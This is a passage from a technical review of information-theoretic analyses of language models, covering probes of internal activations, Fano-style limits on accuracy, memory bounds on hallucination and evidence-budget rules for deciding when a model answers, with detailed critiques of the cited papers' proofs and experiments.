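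Even a good probe may point to the wrong part of the network. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a truth probe into smaller features and removed them from the model in turn. Removing features chosen partly by their activity on real inputs changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time. Removing the features that best matched the probe's weights changed it only about a third as often.

### Values a model holds but does not output

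Models often contain facts that can be read from their activations but are missing from their outputs. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared ways of ranking candidate answers to factual questions. Across three language models, a score computed from the activations revealed more knowledge than any score computed from the outputs, with an average relative gap of 40%.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* studies the same gap for facts in the prompt. In one task, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple", adds filler, sets KEY2 to "banana", adds more filler and asks for KEY1. In the other, it assigns several values to one key and asks for the first one. Each value is one of about 50 words, so guessing succeeds about 2% of the time. The filler is mostly neutral text but repeats the competing value 12 times. The researchers trained linear probes on the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and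 tested them on new trials in which the model had output a wrong value.

| Task | Filler tokens per block | Model's accuracy among the candidates | Probe's accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 25.5% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0% | 39.0% |
| First value | 256 | 7.4% | 35.4% |
| First value | 512 | 0% | 12.4% |

In the first row, a probe on the middle layer scored 8% and one on the input embeddings scored 2%. The right value therefore became readable at the last position only in the later layers, and the probe itself could not have retrieved it from the earlier text. Like the probe, the model's output layer is a linear function of the final activations, apart from a normalisation step. The two differ mostly in their weights, and the probe's were better for this task.

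However, the 2% guessing rate is too low a baseline. The competing value appeared many times in these prompts and the right value once, so a probe could find the right value just from which words had occurred and roughly how often, without any information about which key it belonged to. The experiment therefore shows that the value was readable, but not that the model had linked it to KEY1 and then failed to report it. Asking about either key at random after the same text would help separate these explanations.

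Interventions give some evidence about where the failure happens. The researchers copied activations from prompts with random filler into prompts that repeated the competing value. In the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2b, copying the last attention layer's output closed 36% of the gap between the two prompts in how strongly the model preferred the right value. Copying the output of the last feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, widened the gap by 19%. This suggests that attention retrieves the right value and later processing partly overrides it.

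With 1,024 filler tokens, restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on the two-key task from 0 out of 400 to 399 out of 400. This shows that the model can copy a value from nearby text. It provides little evidence about whether the original mention was still readable, because the model could use the restatements instead. The researchers designed control versions that restated something irrelevant or the wrong value, but did not report results for them, so some of the gain could have come from repeating the format.

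### Available and used information

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* turns these findings into a theory. Let D be the value that the prompt specifies, L the final activations at the last position and A the model's choice among the candidates. The paper calls I(D; L) the available information, I(D; A) the used information, and their ratio, I(D; A)/I(D; L), the routing efficiency. The model computes A from L alone, so D → L → A is a Markov chain, and by the data-processing inequality the ratio is at most 1. The researchers chose the values at random, so a positive I(D; A) shows that the model's choice depends on the value in the prompt.

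The ratio is still a poor measure of routing. If the last position's activations identify the prompt, as Nikolaou and colleagues found, the available information is log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, in every condition, and it would be the same in an untrained network. The ratio is then the used information divided by a constant, so we can't learn anything about the activations from it.

The paper works with lower bounds on both quantities. For the first row of the table, the model's 25.5% accuracy implies at least 0.64 bits by Fano's inequality. The same formula gives 3.35 bits for the probe's 73.9% accuracy, which the paper treats only as a proxy because it covers error trials alone. The ratio of these figures is 19%, which is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true ratio. The true ratio could be as low as 11%, since the available information is 5.64 bits. It could also be 100% if the model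 consistently replaced each value it got wrong with a different, fixed one.

The paper's difference certificate is more promising. For any probe f,

I(D; L) − I(D; A) ≥ I(D; f(L)) − I(D; A)

This holds because a probe's output cannot carry more information about D than the activations it reads. If the right-hand side is positive, the activations hold readable information that the answer lacks. But showing that it is positive requires an upper bound on I(D; A), and Fano's inequality gives only a lower bound.

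The earlier system, which always outputs the letter after the right one, gives answers that carry the full 2 bits, but Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of only 0.42 bits. A probe that is right 74% of the time, with its errors spread evenly, carries 0.76 bits. Subtracting the lower bound from the probe's 0.76 bits wrongly suggests that the system leaves 0.34 bits of information unused.

The remedy is to calculate I(D; A) from a confusion table, which records how often each right value led to each answer. A table for 50 values has 2,500 cells, far too many for the paper's 800 trials, so the experiment would need fewer candidates or many more trials. Even without a table, the second row of results is better evidence than the first. In the second row, the model was wrong on every trial, and 97% of its errors were wrong candidates, so the probe was right on at least 38% of all trials. By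 Fano's inequality, that is about 1.2 bits before allowing for sampling error. If the model repeated a randomly chosen competing value, its answers would carry only 0.03 bits. The activations would then hold more than one bit of readable information that the answers lacked.

How much information counts as used also depends on what counts as the output. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an image contained a particular object and requested a one-word reply, which carries at most 1 bit. Probes on the internal activations recovered nearly everything about the scene. Probes on the scores for "yes" and "no" mostly recovered things that affected the answer, such as noise in the image. Probes given the scores for more of the top-scoring words also recovered the object's material and size, which the question didn't ask about. An evaluator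 who counts these scores as output will therefore find more "used" information than one who counts only the reply, even though the model's behavior is the same.

### Whether information decays with distance

To explain why the models fail with long filler, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* argues that information decays geometrically with distance. The argument rests on the stronger data-processing inequalities mentioned earlier, whose limits multiply along a chain of noisy steps. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, survey these results. The contraction coefficient of a step from X to Y is the largest share of information that can survive it:

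η = the highest possible value of I(U; Y) / I(U; X), over all chains U → X → Y

If each token of filler had a coefficient of 0.99, at most 0.003% of the information could survive 1,024 tokens.

In a transformer, the last position can read the original assignment directly through attention, however much filler lies between them, instead of receiving it along such a chain. Polyanskiy and Wu handle networks with several routes by multiplying the coefficients along each route and adding the results, leaving out any route that contains a shorter one. Adding one direct link from the assignment to the last position, with a final step whose coefficient is still 0.99, removes the long route from the sum. The limit on how much information survives then rises from 0.003% to 99% and no longer depends on distance.

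In any case, the coefficients are not below 1, because a trained network computes its activations deterministically, and a deterministic step has a coefficient of 1 unless it gives the same output for every input. Suppose two inputs give different outputs, and a fair coin U picks between them. The input contains 1 bit of information about U, and the output still reveals U, so no information about U is lost. The product of the coefficients is then 1, and the bound reduces to the ordinary data-processing inequality, which allows any rate of decay, including none.

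The paper also claims that the decay is exact for a step that copies its input with probability α and otherwise outputs noise. The proof assumes that the receiver knows which symbols were copied, so the claim is correct if the noise is recognisable, as when a symbol arrives blank, but wrong if the noise looks like a real value. Suppose a step copies a fair bit 80% of the time and otherwise replaces it with a new coin toss. The claim implies that the output carries 0.8 bits about the input, but the output is wrong 10% of the time and carries only 0.53 bits.

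The measurements do not fit steady decay either. In one set of runs on the two-key task, Qwen2.5-3B chose the right candidate 99.9% of the time with 128 filler tokens in each block, so its answers carried at least 99.7% of the possible information. At a constant rate of loss per token, about 99.4% of the possible information would remain at 256 tokens, but accuracy among the candidates was 16%. The type of filler mattered as much as its length. When 128 copies of a single neutral token replaced the usual filler, accuracy was 8%. In a more natural task about notes, Gemma-2-9b's accuracy rose with distance, from 33% with no filler to 82% with 2,048 tokens, as the model stopped declining to answer.

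Readability may well fall with distance, and the probe's drop from 74% to 39% between 256 and 512 tokens suggests that it did here. Competition between values is another possible cause. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates to several keys and asked for the final values, which appeared just before the question. Accuracy still fell towards zero as the number of earlier updates grew, and the wrong answers were overwritten values.

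## Limits on accuracy and hallucination from missing information and finite memory

Information theory's firmest results about models concern what they cannot do. Several researchers have used such results to argue that language models must hallucinate, which in this section means stating falsehoods as fact. The argument needs a further step, because a model that can't give the right answer could decline to answer instead of stating a falsehood.

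### When the input does not contain the answer

Suppose a model has to say which of 1,000 employees approved a payment. Each is equally likely, and the model's only source is a context that carries 3 bits about the answer. The answer has log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, of entropy, so at least 6.97 bits remain whatever the model does with the context. Fano's inequality then requires

h(ε) + ε log₂ 999 ≥ 6.97

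The smallest error rate that satisfies this is about 60.2%, so no model can be right more than 39.8% of the time. How close a model can get to that figure depends on what the 3 bits are about.

| What the context does | Information | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Names one employee, who is the right one 39.8% of the time | 3 bits | 39.8% |
| Names the right employee in 30.1% of cases and is blank in the rest | 3 bits | 30.2% |
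| Gives the right employee's department, one of eight with 125 people each | 3 bits | 0.8% |

The cap of 39.8% holds in all three cases, but in the last one it is about 50 times too high. Accuracy depends only on the probability of the most likely answer, while entropy depends on the probabilities of all the answers. The exact limit is the probability of the most likely answer, averaged over contexts. Anyone who knows the probabilities well enough to calculate the remaining entropy can also calculate this limit, so Fano's inequality is useful only when someone knows just a limit on the information, such as the length of a summary.

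Fano's inequality also counts a refusal as an error. In the second row, a model that answers only when the context names somebody is right 30.1% of the time and never says anything false. The inequality therefore shows that at least 60.2% of the questions will not get a right answer, but not that the model must hallucinate on any of them. Retrieving the approval record would supply the missing 6.97 bits and remove the limit. A larger model would not help unless its weights held the answer, and then the Markov premise would fail.

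### Recovering a speaker's meaning from text

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, apply the ceiling argument to meaning. Let M be what a speaker means, U the utterance, and C everything else about the situation. The uncertainty that the utterance leaves about the meaning splits into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

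The uncertainty about the meaning given the utterance, H(M | U), has two parts. The first is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who knows the situation, which the paper assumes is small because people usually understand each other. The second is the information about the meaning that the situation adds to the utterance. The paper's theorem uses H(M | U) in Fano's inequality to cap how often anyone can recover the meaning from any representation of the utterance, including a language model's activations. The argument is sound if the model sees only the utterance and its weights contain no information about that particular occasion.

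They first tested the theorem on six artificial languages with 10 meanings, 10 situations and 15 utterances. Some utterances always have the same meaning. The others reveal nothing about the meaning on their own, but determine it when combined with the situation. The languages differ in how often speakers use utterances with a fixed meaning. A small network trained to guess the meaning from the utterance stayed below the theorem's cap on accuracy in every language. This was almost certain to happen, since the researchers knew the entropies exactly and Fano's inequality is a theorem. The languages are more useful for showing how loose the cap is. If 60% of utterances have a fixed meaning, the best possible listener who hears only the utterance is right 64% of the time, while Fano's inequality allows about 80%.

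The first test on natural language used Mandarin, whose speakers often drop pronouns that the listener can infer. The researchers took about 905,000 short utterances from television subtitles, each with exactly one pronoun, which was dropped in 20.3% of them. They trained small networks to identify the pronoun from the activations of six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, three of which had also learned from images. They calculated an accuracy ceiling of 94%, and every model stayed below it. The models did little better than the 85% accuracy of a rule that copies the pronoun if it is present and otherwise guesses "I".

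However, the 94% is not a ceiling for these models. To calculate H(M | U), the researchers recorded only which of the 12 pronouns, if any, appeared in the utterance and ignored the other words, which can help identify a missing pronoun. In the paper's example about having chewing gum, the missing pronoun is "you", which is a good guess because the sentence is a question. Ignoring the other words overstates the uncertainty and makes the ceiling too low for a model that reads the whole sentence. A model that inferred every dropped pronoun from the other words would score 100% without contradicting the theorem.

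The 94% ceiling is too high for a listener who hears only the pronoun. It implies about 0.54 bits of remaining uncertainty per utterance, all from the fifth of utterances that drop the pronoun, which therefore have about 2.6 bits each. Applying Fano's inequality to those utterances alone gives at most 53% accuracy on them, and about 90% overall. The pooled calculation is looser because it allows for errors on utterances that state the pronoun.

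A second theorem covers meanings on a continuous scale, such as colours, where a guess is right if it is within a distance r of the truth. Its proof uses reference points at least 2r apart, matches each meaning to the nearest one, and applies Fano's inequality to identifying that point. The proof wrongly assumes that a guess within r of the true meaning always has the same nearest point, which can fail when the meaning is almost equally close to two points. Suppose meanings lie on a line from 0 to 2, r is 0.5, and the reference points are 0, 1 and 2. If the meaning is always within 0.01 of 0.5, and the utterance doesn't reveal on which side, the theorem caps accuracy at about 77%, but a listener who always guesses 0.5 is right every time because the guess is always within r of the truth.

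The paper's 70% ceiling for a colour-naming game therefore lacks a valid proof, although all six models scored below it. The researchers also estimated the remaining uncertainty from a classifier's average loss, which tends to overestimate that uncertainty and would again make the ceiling too low.

The paper's title is also stronger than the theorems support. The paper defines the situation to include the earlier conversation, which text corpora usually contain and a chatbot normally sees. The theorems limit what anyone can recover from an isolated utterance, so a longer prompt can remove the limit, and a model that asks "Who do you mean?" states nothing false. A larger model can get closer to the true ceiling, as Cheng and Cotterell say models above 14 billion parameters might, but it can't exceed it.

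### A reliability ceiling without a measurement

The reliability ceiling discussed earlier is the share of uncertainty about the right output that the input resolves. In the payment example, it is 3 bits out of 9.97, or 30%. Majumdar's working paper *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, 2026) divides the remaining uncertainty into two gaps. More context can close the resolvable gap, as the approval record would in the payment example. The subjective gap remains because the right output depends on taste or judgement and has no fixed value. According to the paper, arithmetic has neither gap, factual questions have only the resolvable gap, and creative writing has both.

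The main text treats close scores among the five best models on a public benchmark as a sign that models have hit a ceiling, but it doesn't estimate the ceiling for any task. On most writing benchmarks, the best models scored close together and well below the maximum. Mathematics benchmarks with similarly close scores had nearly perfect top scores, and results on question-answering benchmarks were mixed. This pattern fits the theory, but models may also score alike because they learned from similar data or because graders are inconsistent. The scores also don't measure how many bits the prompt carries about the output.

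The paper also claims that models must fail on long outputs because they write one token at a time. If the chance of an error at each token is at most e, it says, then the chance of an error somewhere in L tokens is at least

1 − exp(−eL)

With e at 1% and n at 1,000 tokens, the formula 1 − (1 − e)^n gives a probability of over 99.995% that the output contains at least one error. But a maximum error rate per token cannot imply a minimum for the whole output, because a model that never makes an error also satisfies the assumption. The formula would be correct if every token had at least a 1% chance of error, but then someone would have to show that better models can't reduce that rate.

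More parameters can't close the resolvable gap if the weights also lack the missing information. The subjective gap gives no reason to expect hallucination. A model asked for a poem will almost never produce the exact poem a reader had in mind, but writing a different one isn't stating a falsehood.

### The memory needed to reject false claims

A different limit applies when the model has seen every fact but can't store them all. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a large set of plausible claims. A few, chosen at random, are true, so no pattern distinguishes them from the rest. The model sees every true claim in training, and all other claims count as false. It then scores its confidence in any claim from 0 to 1. Its memory budget is the mutual information between its weights and the set of true claims.

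Their main theorem concerns the limit in which the number of facts grows and the share of claims that are true shrinks towards zero. Let P be the distribution of scores on true claims and Q the distribution on false ones. The memory needed per fact is the smallest value of D(P ‖ Q) that meets the chosen limits on error. If a model accepts every fact and also a fraction q of the false claims, this comes to

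D(P ‖ Q) = log₂ (1/q) bits

A model that accepts one in 1,000 false claims therefore needs about 10 bits of memory per fact, and each halving of that rate requires one more bit per fact. Computer scientists already knew this formula from Bloom filters, which are compact data structures that test whether an item belongs to a set, with occasional false positives. The new theorem extends it to graded confidence and to models that also miss some facts.

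Log-loss, the usual training objective, penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. A model with limited memory does best under log-loss by giving every fact the same high confidence, giving a fraction of false claims that same confidence, and giving all other claims zero. For example, with 6.6 bits per fact, a model could give 90% confidence to every fact and to 1% of the false claims. No confidence cutoff can separate the facts from that 1%.

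This tendency to hallucinate rather than forget comes from the loss as well as from limited memory. Log-loss is infinite when a model gives a fact a score of zero, so a model trained on it must avoid forgetting facts. Guo and Li also analyse yes-or-no decisions with separate limits on missed facts and accepted falsehoods. In that setting, a model can forget some facts and use the freed memory to reject more false claims.

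The paper's claim that a model needs unlimited memory to eliminate hallucinations, unless it rejects everything, is true only in the limit of infinitely many false claims. If there are 365 plausible claims for every true one, as with birthdays, a model can store the exact set of true claims in just under 10 bits per fact and never accept a false one. An 8-billion-parameter model that stored 2 bits per parameter would have room for about 1.6 billion such facts if it stored nothing else. The paper argues that real budgets are much smaller, because language and reasoning skills also take up memory and training discourages pure memorisation. Whether a given model is short of memory for a given kind of fact is therefore an empirical question.

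The experiments support the theory's account of how the errors are distributed. Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Storing that set exactly would take about 58 bits per string, and the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. At one parameter per string, the formula implies that the best strategy gives about a quarter of false strings the same confidence as true ones. The trained models did give some false strings high scores, and the divergence between their score distributions was only about 12% above the minimum for their error levels.

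The researchers then fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 random ID numbers or real book numbers (ISBNs). The divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum. The book numbers showed no clear advantage, although the model would have seen their format in pretraining. Fine-tuning stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter, so parameter counts are a poor guide to the memory available for a set of facts.

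A larger model relaxes the limit by adding memory, and retrieval avoids it by keeping the facts outside the weights. A model that rejects more claims accepts fewer false ones but also rejects more facts. Even when memory is too small, the theorem concerns claims that someone puts to the model, so a model that would accept a false birthday when asked about it may never write that birthday on its own.

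### Rules and facts in one budget

*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, the 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues, which shares an author with Guo and Li's, turns this into an explicit trade-off. Let α be the share of facts the model accepts, β the share of false claims it accepts, and R the information in bits that its scores carry per fact. In the same limit of rare facts,

β ≥ 2^(−(R + h(α))/α)

With 6.64 bits per fact, the bound gives these figures:

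| Facts accepted | Minimum share of false claims accepted |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.42% |
| 50% | 0.0025% |
| 10% | less than 10⁻²¹ |

A model that stores only one fact in ten can use ten times as much memory for each fact it keeps. The paper is correct that the hallucination rate cannot fall to zero while recall stays above some fixed level, but a rate of 10⁻²¹ would never matter in practice. Abstention can therefore make hallucination negligible, though it makes the model less useful.

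Real knowledge also contains patterns. Xu and colleagues therefore add rules that generate further facts from basic ones. If Bob is Alice's father and Carol is Bob's mother, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. Let S be the training data, W the weights, Θ the rules, F the basic facts, Z all the facts that follow from both, and K the record of which of these facts appeared in training. The information in the weights about the training data splits exactly into three parts:

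I(W; S) = I(W; Θ) + I(W; F | Θ) + I(W; K | Z)

A model's information about its training data consists of the rules it has learned, the basic facts it has stored, and a record of which examples it saw. Only the stored facts help it reject false basic claims. Suppose a model can hold 1 million bits about its training data, which includes 100,000 basic facts. If all the bits go to those facts, each gets 10 bits, and a model that accepts every fact must also accept at least about 0.1% of false claims. If the rules take 300,000 bits and the record of examples takes another 100,000, each fact gets 6 bits and the minimum rises to about 1.6%.

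A model can therefore learn the rules perfectly, generalise well and still hallucinate about basic facts. The calculation assumes that the basic facts are random and independent of the rules, that they are rare among plausible claims, and that the model accepts all of them. It doesn't show how training divides the memory, and nobody has measured the three parts in a real language model.

The paper also studies a model that represents everything with a single bell curve. Basic facts cluster around one point and derived facts around another, so a curve wide enough to cover both also covers the space between them. If the clusters are 2 units apart and have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.71, accepting 90% of each means accepting at least 92% of the false candidates that the model itself generates. Changing the mix of training data can't lower this minimum. But the minimum is this high because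 the model has only one peak, and a model with two peaks would avoid much of the error, so we can infer little about language models from this result.

More relevant evidence comes from transformers trained on artificial family-tree-like relations. The researchers counted the false basic claims that scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring true fact. Small and medium models generally did best with an intermediate share of derived facts in training. At a fixed size, raising the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 increased the number of false claims accepted. Larger models were less sensitive to the mix. These results fit the idea of a shared budget, but other training difficulties could also explain them. The count is also fragile because a single true fact with a very low score lowers the cutoff for every claim.

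### Facts that appear only once in training

In the best-known argument that language models must hallucinate, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that a calibrated model must generate false statements at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. A model is calibrated here if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur. The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from patterns in the data. The argument uses neither mutual information nor limited memory.

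Suppose the training data contains 10,000 statements of birthdays, and 2,000 of them concern someone whose birthday appears only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining data lacks that birthday. By the same reasoning, about 20% of new statements from the same source will concern birthdays that the training data lacks. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. About 20% of a calibrated model's output must therefore concern birthdays it hasn't seen, and almost all of those statements are false because the model can only guess the dates.

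The once-seen facts are used only to estimate how much is missing. The result holds even if the model has unlimited memory and remembers every one of them correctly. Guo and Li point out that calibration forces a model to put probability on facts it has not seen, whereas in their setting every unseen claim is false. More parameters therefore help only with facts that a model has seen but can't store. Retrieval, or training data that covers more of the facts, helps with those it has never seen.

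The argument that a model must hallucinate assumes the model is calibrated, which no longer holds if it abstains. A model that only repeats statements from its training data never hallucinates if the data is correct, but it isn't calibrated, because it gives no probability to the missing 20%. Kalai and Vempala extended the argument in 2025 with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang. They showed that the error rate in generating statements is at least about twice the error rate in judging whether statements are valid, minus some corrections. One correction is for miscalibration, and it can be large enough to make the bound vacuous. The paper notes that a system which looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" would not hallucinate.

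Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, so the bound is a good explanation of why they hallucinate at that stage. It doesn't show that they must keep hallucinating after further training. "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations", a version of the paper published in *Nature* in 2026, points to a cause that developers can change. If a benchmark counts only right answers, a guess never scores worse than a refusal and sometimes scores better.

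### Karpowicz's impossibility theorem

Karpowicz (2025) makes a much broader claim in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, whose first version sets out to explain why "it is impossible to create large language models that do not hallucinate". It describes a model as an auction in which components, such as attention heads, hold private knowledge and bid to influence the response. Each component's payoff is the value it places on the response minus a payment. The theorem lists four properties and states that no model can have all of them when a query requires knowledge from several components.

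| Property | Formal condition |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | No component can raise its payoff by misreporting its knowledge, whatever the others do |
| Information conservation | The payments add up to zero |
| Knowledge revelation | A component that reports truthfully never has a negative payoff |
| Optimality | The response has the least missing or fabricated knowledge that the model's accessible true knowledge allows |

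The proof relies on the Green–Laffont theorem from economics. The theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a mechanism that makes honesty everyone's best strategy and also picks the best outcome needs payments that don't generally add up to zero. This leaves the question of how the four properties relate to hallucination.

Truthfulness concerns whether components report their own knowledge, not whether the response is true. If a component has stored a false birthday, reporting it truthfully makes the response false.

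The conservation property is the weakest part of the argument. The payments are not information in Shannon's sense, so Karpowicz has to prove a lemma to connect the two. According to the lemma, if the payments add up to zero, the response contains no more information than the query and the model's accessible knowledge. But the proof assumes a form of payment under which a zero total means that no component contributes anything. That conflicts with the premise that the query needs several contributions, even without the economic part of the argument. The paper's own example of conservation also violates the assumption. Two components contribute facts for payments of 1 and 2, and a third combines them for a payment of −3, so the total is zero even though the first two contributed.

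Knowledge revelation is a condition for taking part in the auction. It doesn't ensure that relevant knowledge reaches the user, because a component can have a positive payoff even if the response doesn't use that component's knowledge.

Optimality comes closest to what a user would want, and it undermines the paper's conclusion. The first version argues that because the payments can't add up to zero, responses must contain some "creativity", meaning more information than was available. But the lemma shows only that a zero total is sufficient to prevent this, not that it is necessary. An optimal response contains only knowledge the model can derive from the query and from true things it knows, so it doesn't exceed the available information, whatever the payments are.

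A simple program shows the gap between the theorem and the claim. Suppose one table lists the city where each person was born, and another lists the country of each city. The program uses both to look up the country where a person was born, and outputs "I don't know" if an entry is missing. If the tables are correct, its output is never false, even though every answer needs both tables. The theorem could at most show that payments invented for the two tables can't have all the desired properties.

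The paper's opening example also shows that a model can avoid hallucination by abstaining on what it doesn't know, without removing any of the theorem's premises. In the example, a model knows that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement but not how the talks ended. It can truthfully say so, using everything it knows. The paper's only objection is that this answer "may appear unsatisfying". Retrieval can remove the premise that a query needs several components, if one passage contains the whole answer. The theorem doesn't mention model size, so using a larger model doesn't change it.

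The proof also assumes that the components' knowledge is statistically independent. The paper admits that attention heads share signals but argues that correlation would only strengthen the result. It supports this claim with findings about human auctions, not with a proof for the model it describes.

The later version is more careful. It calls its results "conditional obstructions", states what each theorem depends on, and doesn't claim to prove that any output is false. It also turns some earlier assertions into explicit assumptions. For example, the first version asserted that unlimited reasoning creates no new information. The later one derives this from the assumption that two sets of knowledge carry the same information whenever the same conclusions follow from them. Under that assumption, a set of facts carries the same information as everything that follows from it, almost by definition.

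## Information budgets and uncertainty scores that decide when a model should answer

A model that can decline to answer needs a rule for when to do so. Some proposed rules allow an answer only if the evidence supplies enough bits of information. Others withhold the answer if the question's uncertainty score is too high.

### The cost of changing a probability

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 5% without a document and 90% with it. Let Q be its distribution over all possible answers without the document, and P its distribution with the document. The KL divergence D(P ‖ Q) measures how much the document changed the model's distribution, and the two probabilities of the right answer determine its minimum.

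1. Sort the possible answers into successes and failures. P gives the successes a total probability of p, and Q gives them q.
2. Among the successes, the terms P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)) add up to at least p ln(p/q). This is the log-sum inequality, which becomes an equality when P is the same multiple of Q for every answer in the group.
3. By the same inequality, the failures contribute at least (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

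Adding the two gives

D(P ‖ Q) ≥ D(Ber(p) ‖ Ber(q)) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where Ber(p) is the distribution of a yes-or-no event with probability p. This is a form of the data-processing inequality, because collapsing many outcomes into two cannot increase the divergence. For q = 0.05 and p = 0.9, the minimum is 2.601 − 0.225 = 2.376 nats, or 3.43 bits. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* uses the same example but prints 2.25 nats, which is too low.

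A model can use more bits than it needs to reach a given reliability, or use them to favor a wrong answer. Suppose four answers start at 25% each and the first is right. Moving to 70/10/10/10 uses 0.64 bits, the minimum for reaching 70%. Moving to 70/30/0/0 uses 1.12 bits to reach the same 70%. Moving to 25/75/0/0 uses 1.19 bits and leaves the right answer at 25%. A model needs the minimum number of bits to reach a given reliability, but having them doesn't ensure that it will.

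### Bits-to-trust and the sufficiency ratio

Chlon, Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, turn this inequality into a rule for yes-or-no judgements based on a set of passages. The order of the passages shouldn't matter, but it often changes a model's answer, so they average over orders. Let S_π be the model's distribution when the passages appear in order π, and let q̄ be its average probability of success. Let P be a reference distribution, such as an answer key, that gives success a probability of p. Their "expectation-level decompression law" is

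average over π of D(P ‖ S_π) ≥ D(Ber(p) ‖ Ber(q̄))

They call the left-hand side the information budget. The proof needs one step beyond the basic inequality: the average divergence from several distributions is at least the divergence from their average. The paper acknowledges that the law follows immediately from known results. It uses the law to define two quantities:

- Bits-to-trust is D(Ber(p*) ‖ Ber(q_lo)), where p* is the target reliability and q_lo is the lowest probability of success in any order tried.
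- The information sufficiency ratio is the budget divided by bits-to-trust.

The model answers if the ratio is at least 1 and otherwise abstains or looks for more evidence. With a target of 95%, bits-to-trust is 1.99 nats if q_lo is 10% and 3.52 nats if it is 2%. A budget of 2.0 nats is therefore just enough at 10% but too small at 2%.

That example assumes a budget of 2.0 nats. In the procedure as printed, the budget is the divergence of the reference from the model's probabilities. If the reference is an answer key, p is 1 and the budget is ln(1/q), the model's log-loss on the right answer. This measures how far the model is from the truth, so it grows as the model gets worse. The table applies the procedure with a 95% target to a model whose probabilities don't depend on the order.

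| Probability of the right answer | Budget (nats) | Bits-to-trust (nats) | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 1.99 | 1.15 | Answer |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.49 | 1.40 | Answer |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 6.31 | Answer |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.24 | Abstain |

The rule lets the model answer when it assigns the right answer a probability of only 10%, but makes it abstain when that probability is 99%. The paper also caps each budget term at 6 nats, so the rule abstains when the probability is below about 0.15% as well as when it is above about 98%. The paper's appendix lists more sensible decisions, but with budgets that the procedure can't produce. For example, it lists a budget of 2.95 nats where the average probability of success is 1, but the formula gives 0 in that case when an answer key is used.

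The rule also needs a reference before it can run. Chlon and colleagues suggest a database lookup, a rules engine or a set of unit tests, and they exclude questions that have no such check. But if a database supplies the right answer, the system can output that answer without using the ratio. Unit tests make a better case for the rule because they can reject a draft without supplying a correct one, but the test result alone would be enough to reject it.

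### What the experiments measured

The first experiment used 3,059 items, each with 3 to 60 passages shown in 16 different orders. Averaging predictions over the orders reduced log-loss by 0.104 nats for Qwen2-7B and 0.010 nats for Llama-3.1-8B. Averaging can never increase log-loss relative to the typical single order, so only the size of the gain is informative. Chlon and colleagues also report that the spread between orders grows with the logarithm of the number of passages. Their slope for Qwen2-7B, 0.377, can't be right if the logarithm is natural, because it implies that the mean deviation from the average probability rises by 1.13 between 3 and 60 passages, and that deviation can't exceed 0.5. The reported slopes for larger models are far smaller, at 0.0047 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.0035 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

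In the second experiment, the researchers fixed the prompt at four passages and randomly varied how many of them supported the answer. Increasing the number of supporting passages from zero to three raised the answer rate by 37.5 percentage points and accuracy by 45.6 points, and lowered the hallucination rate by 17.6 points. This is good evidence that relevant passages help. However, each additional supporting passage lowered the measured budget by 0.375 nats. A measure of available evidence should rise as supporting passages are added, but the budget fell, as log-loss should when a model improves.

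The third experiment tested the rule on 528 held-out questions, using a fine-tuned version of the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2 and six orders per question. The model abstained on 24.1% of the questions. The paper reports a hallucination rate of 0.0% to 0.7%, and agreement of 96.2% between the rule's decisions and the correct ones. But the researchers calculated each budget from the probability of the correct outcome, so a user without the answer key could not run the rule. The audit doesn't show how a version without the key would perform.

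The model answered about 400 questions with 80.5% accuracy, so it got about 78 wrong. The paper notes that accuracy and the hallucination rate can differ because it measures hallucination with a separate yes-or-no criterion. For readers who take "hallucination" to mean a false answer, the 80.5% is the relevant figure.

### Removing the evidence

A more natural budget compares the model with itself, with and without the evidence. *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, which shares several authors with the earlier paper, calls the probability of success without the evidence the pseudo-prior. It uses this baseline to audit written reasoning. A second model, the verifier, gives the probability that a claim holds, first with the passages the claim cites (p₁) and then with those passages removed (p₀). The claim passes if

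D(Ber(p₁) ‖ Ber(p₀)) ≥ D(Ber(τ) ‖ Ber(p₀))

where τ is the required confidence.

The amount of information required depends heavily on how the evaluator removes the evidence. If blanking out a passage leaves a baseline of 5%, reaching 90% requires 2.38 nats. If deleting the passage leaves a baseline of 20%, because the model guesses from the surrounding text, it requires 1.15 nats, and a baseline of 50% requires 0.37 nats. No single baseline is the correct one. The paper mostly replaces the cited text with the word "REDACTED", and acknowledges that the model can infer from this that something is missing.

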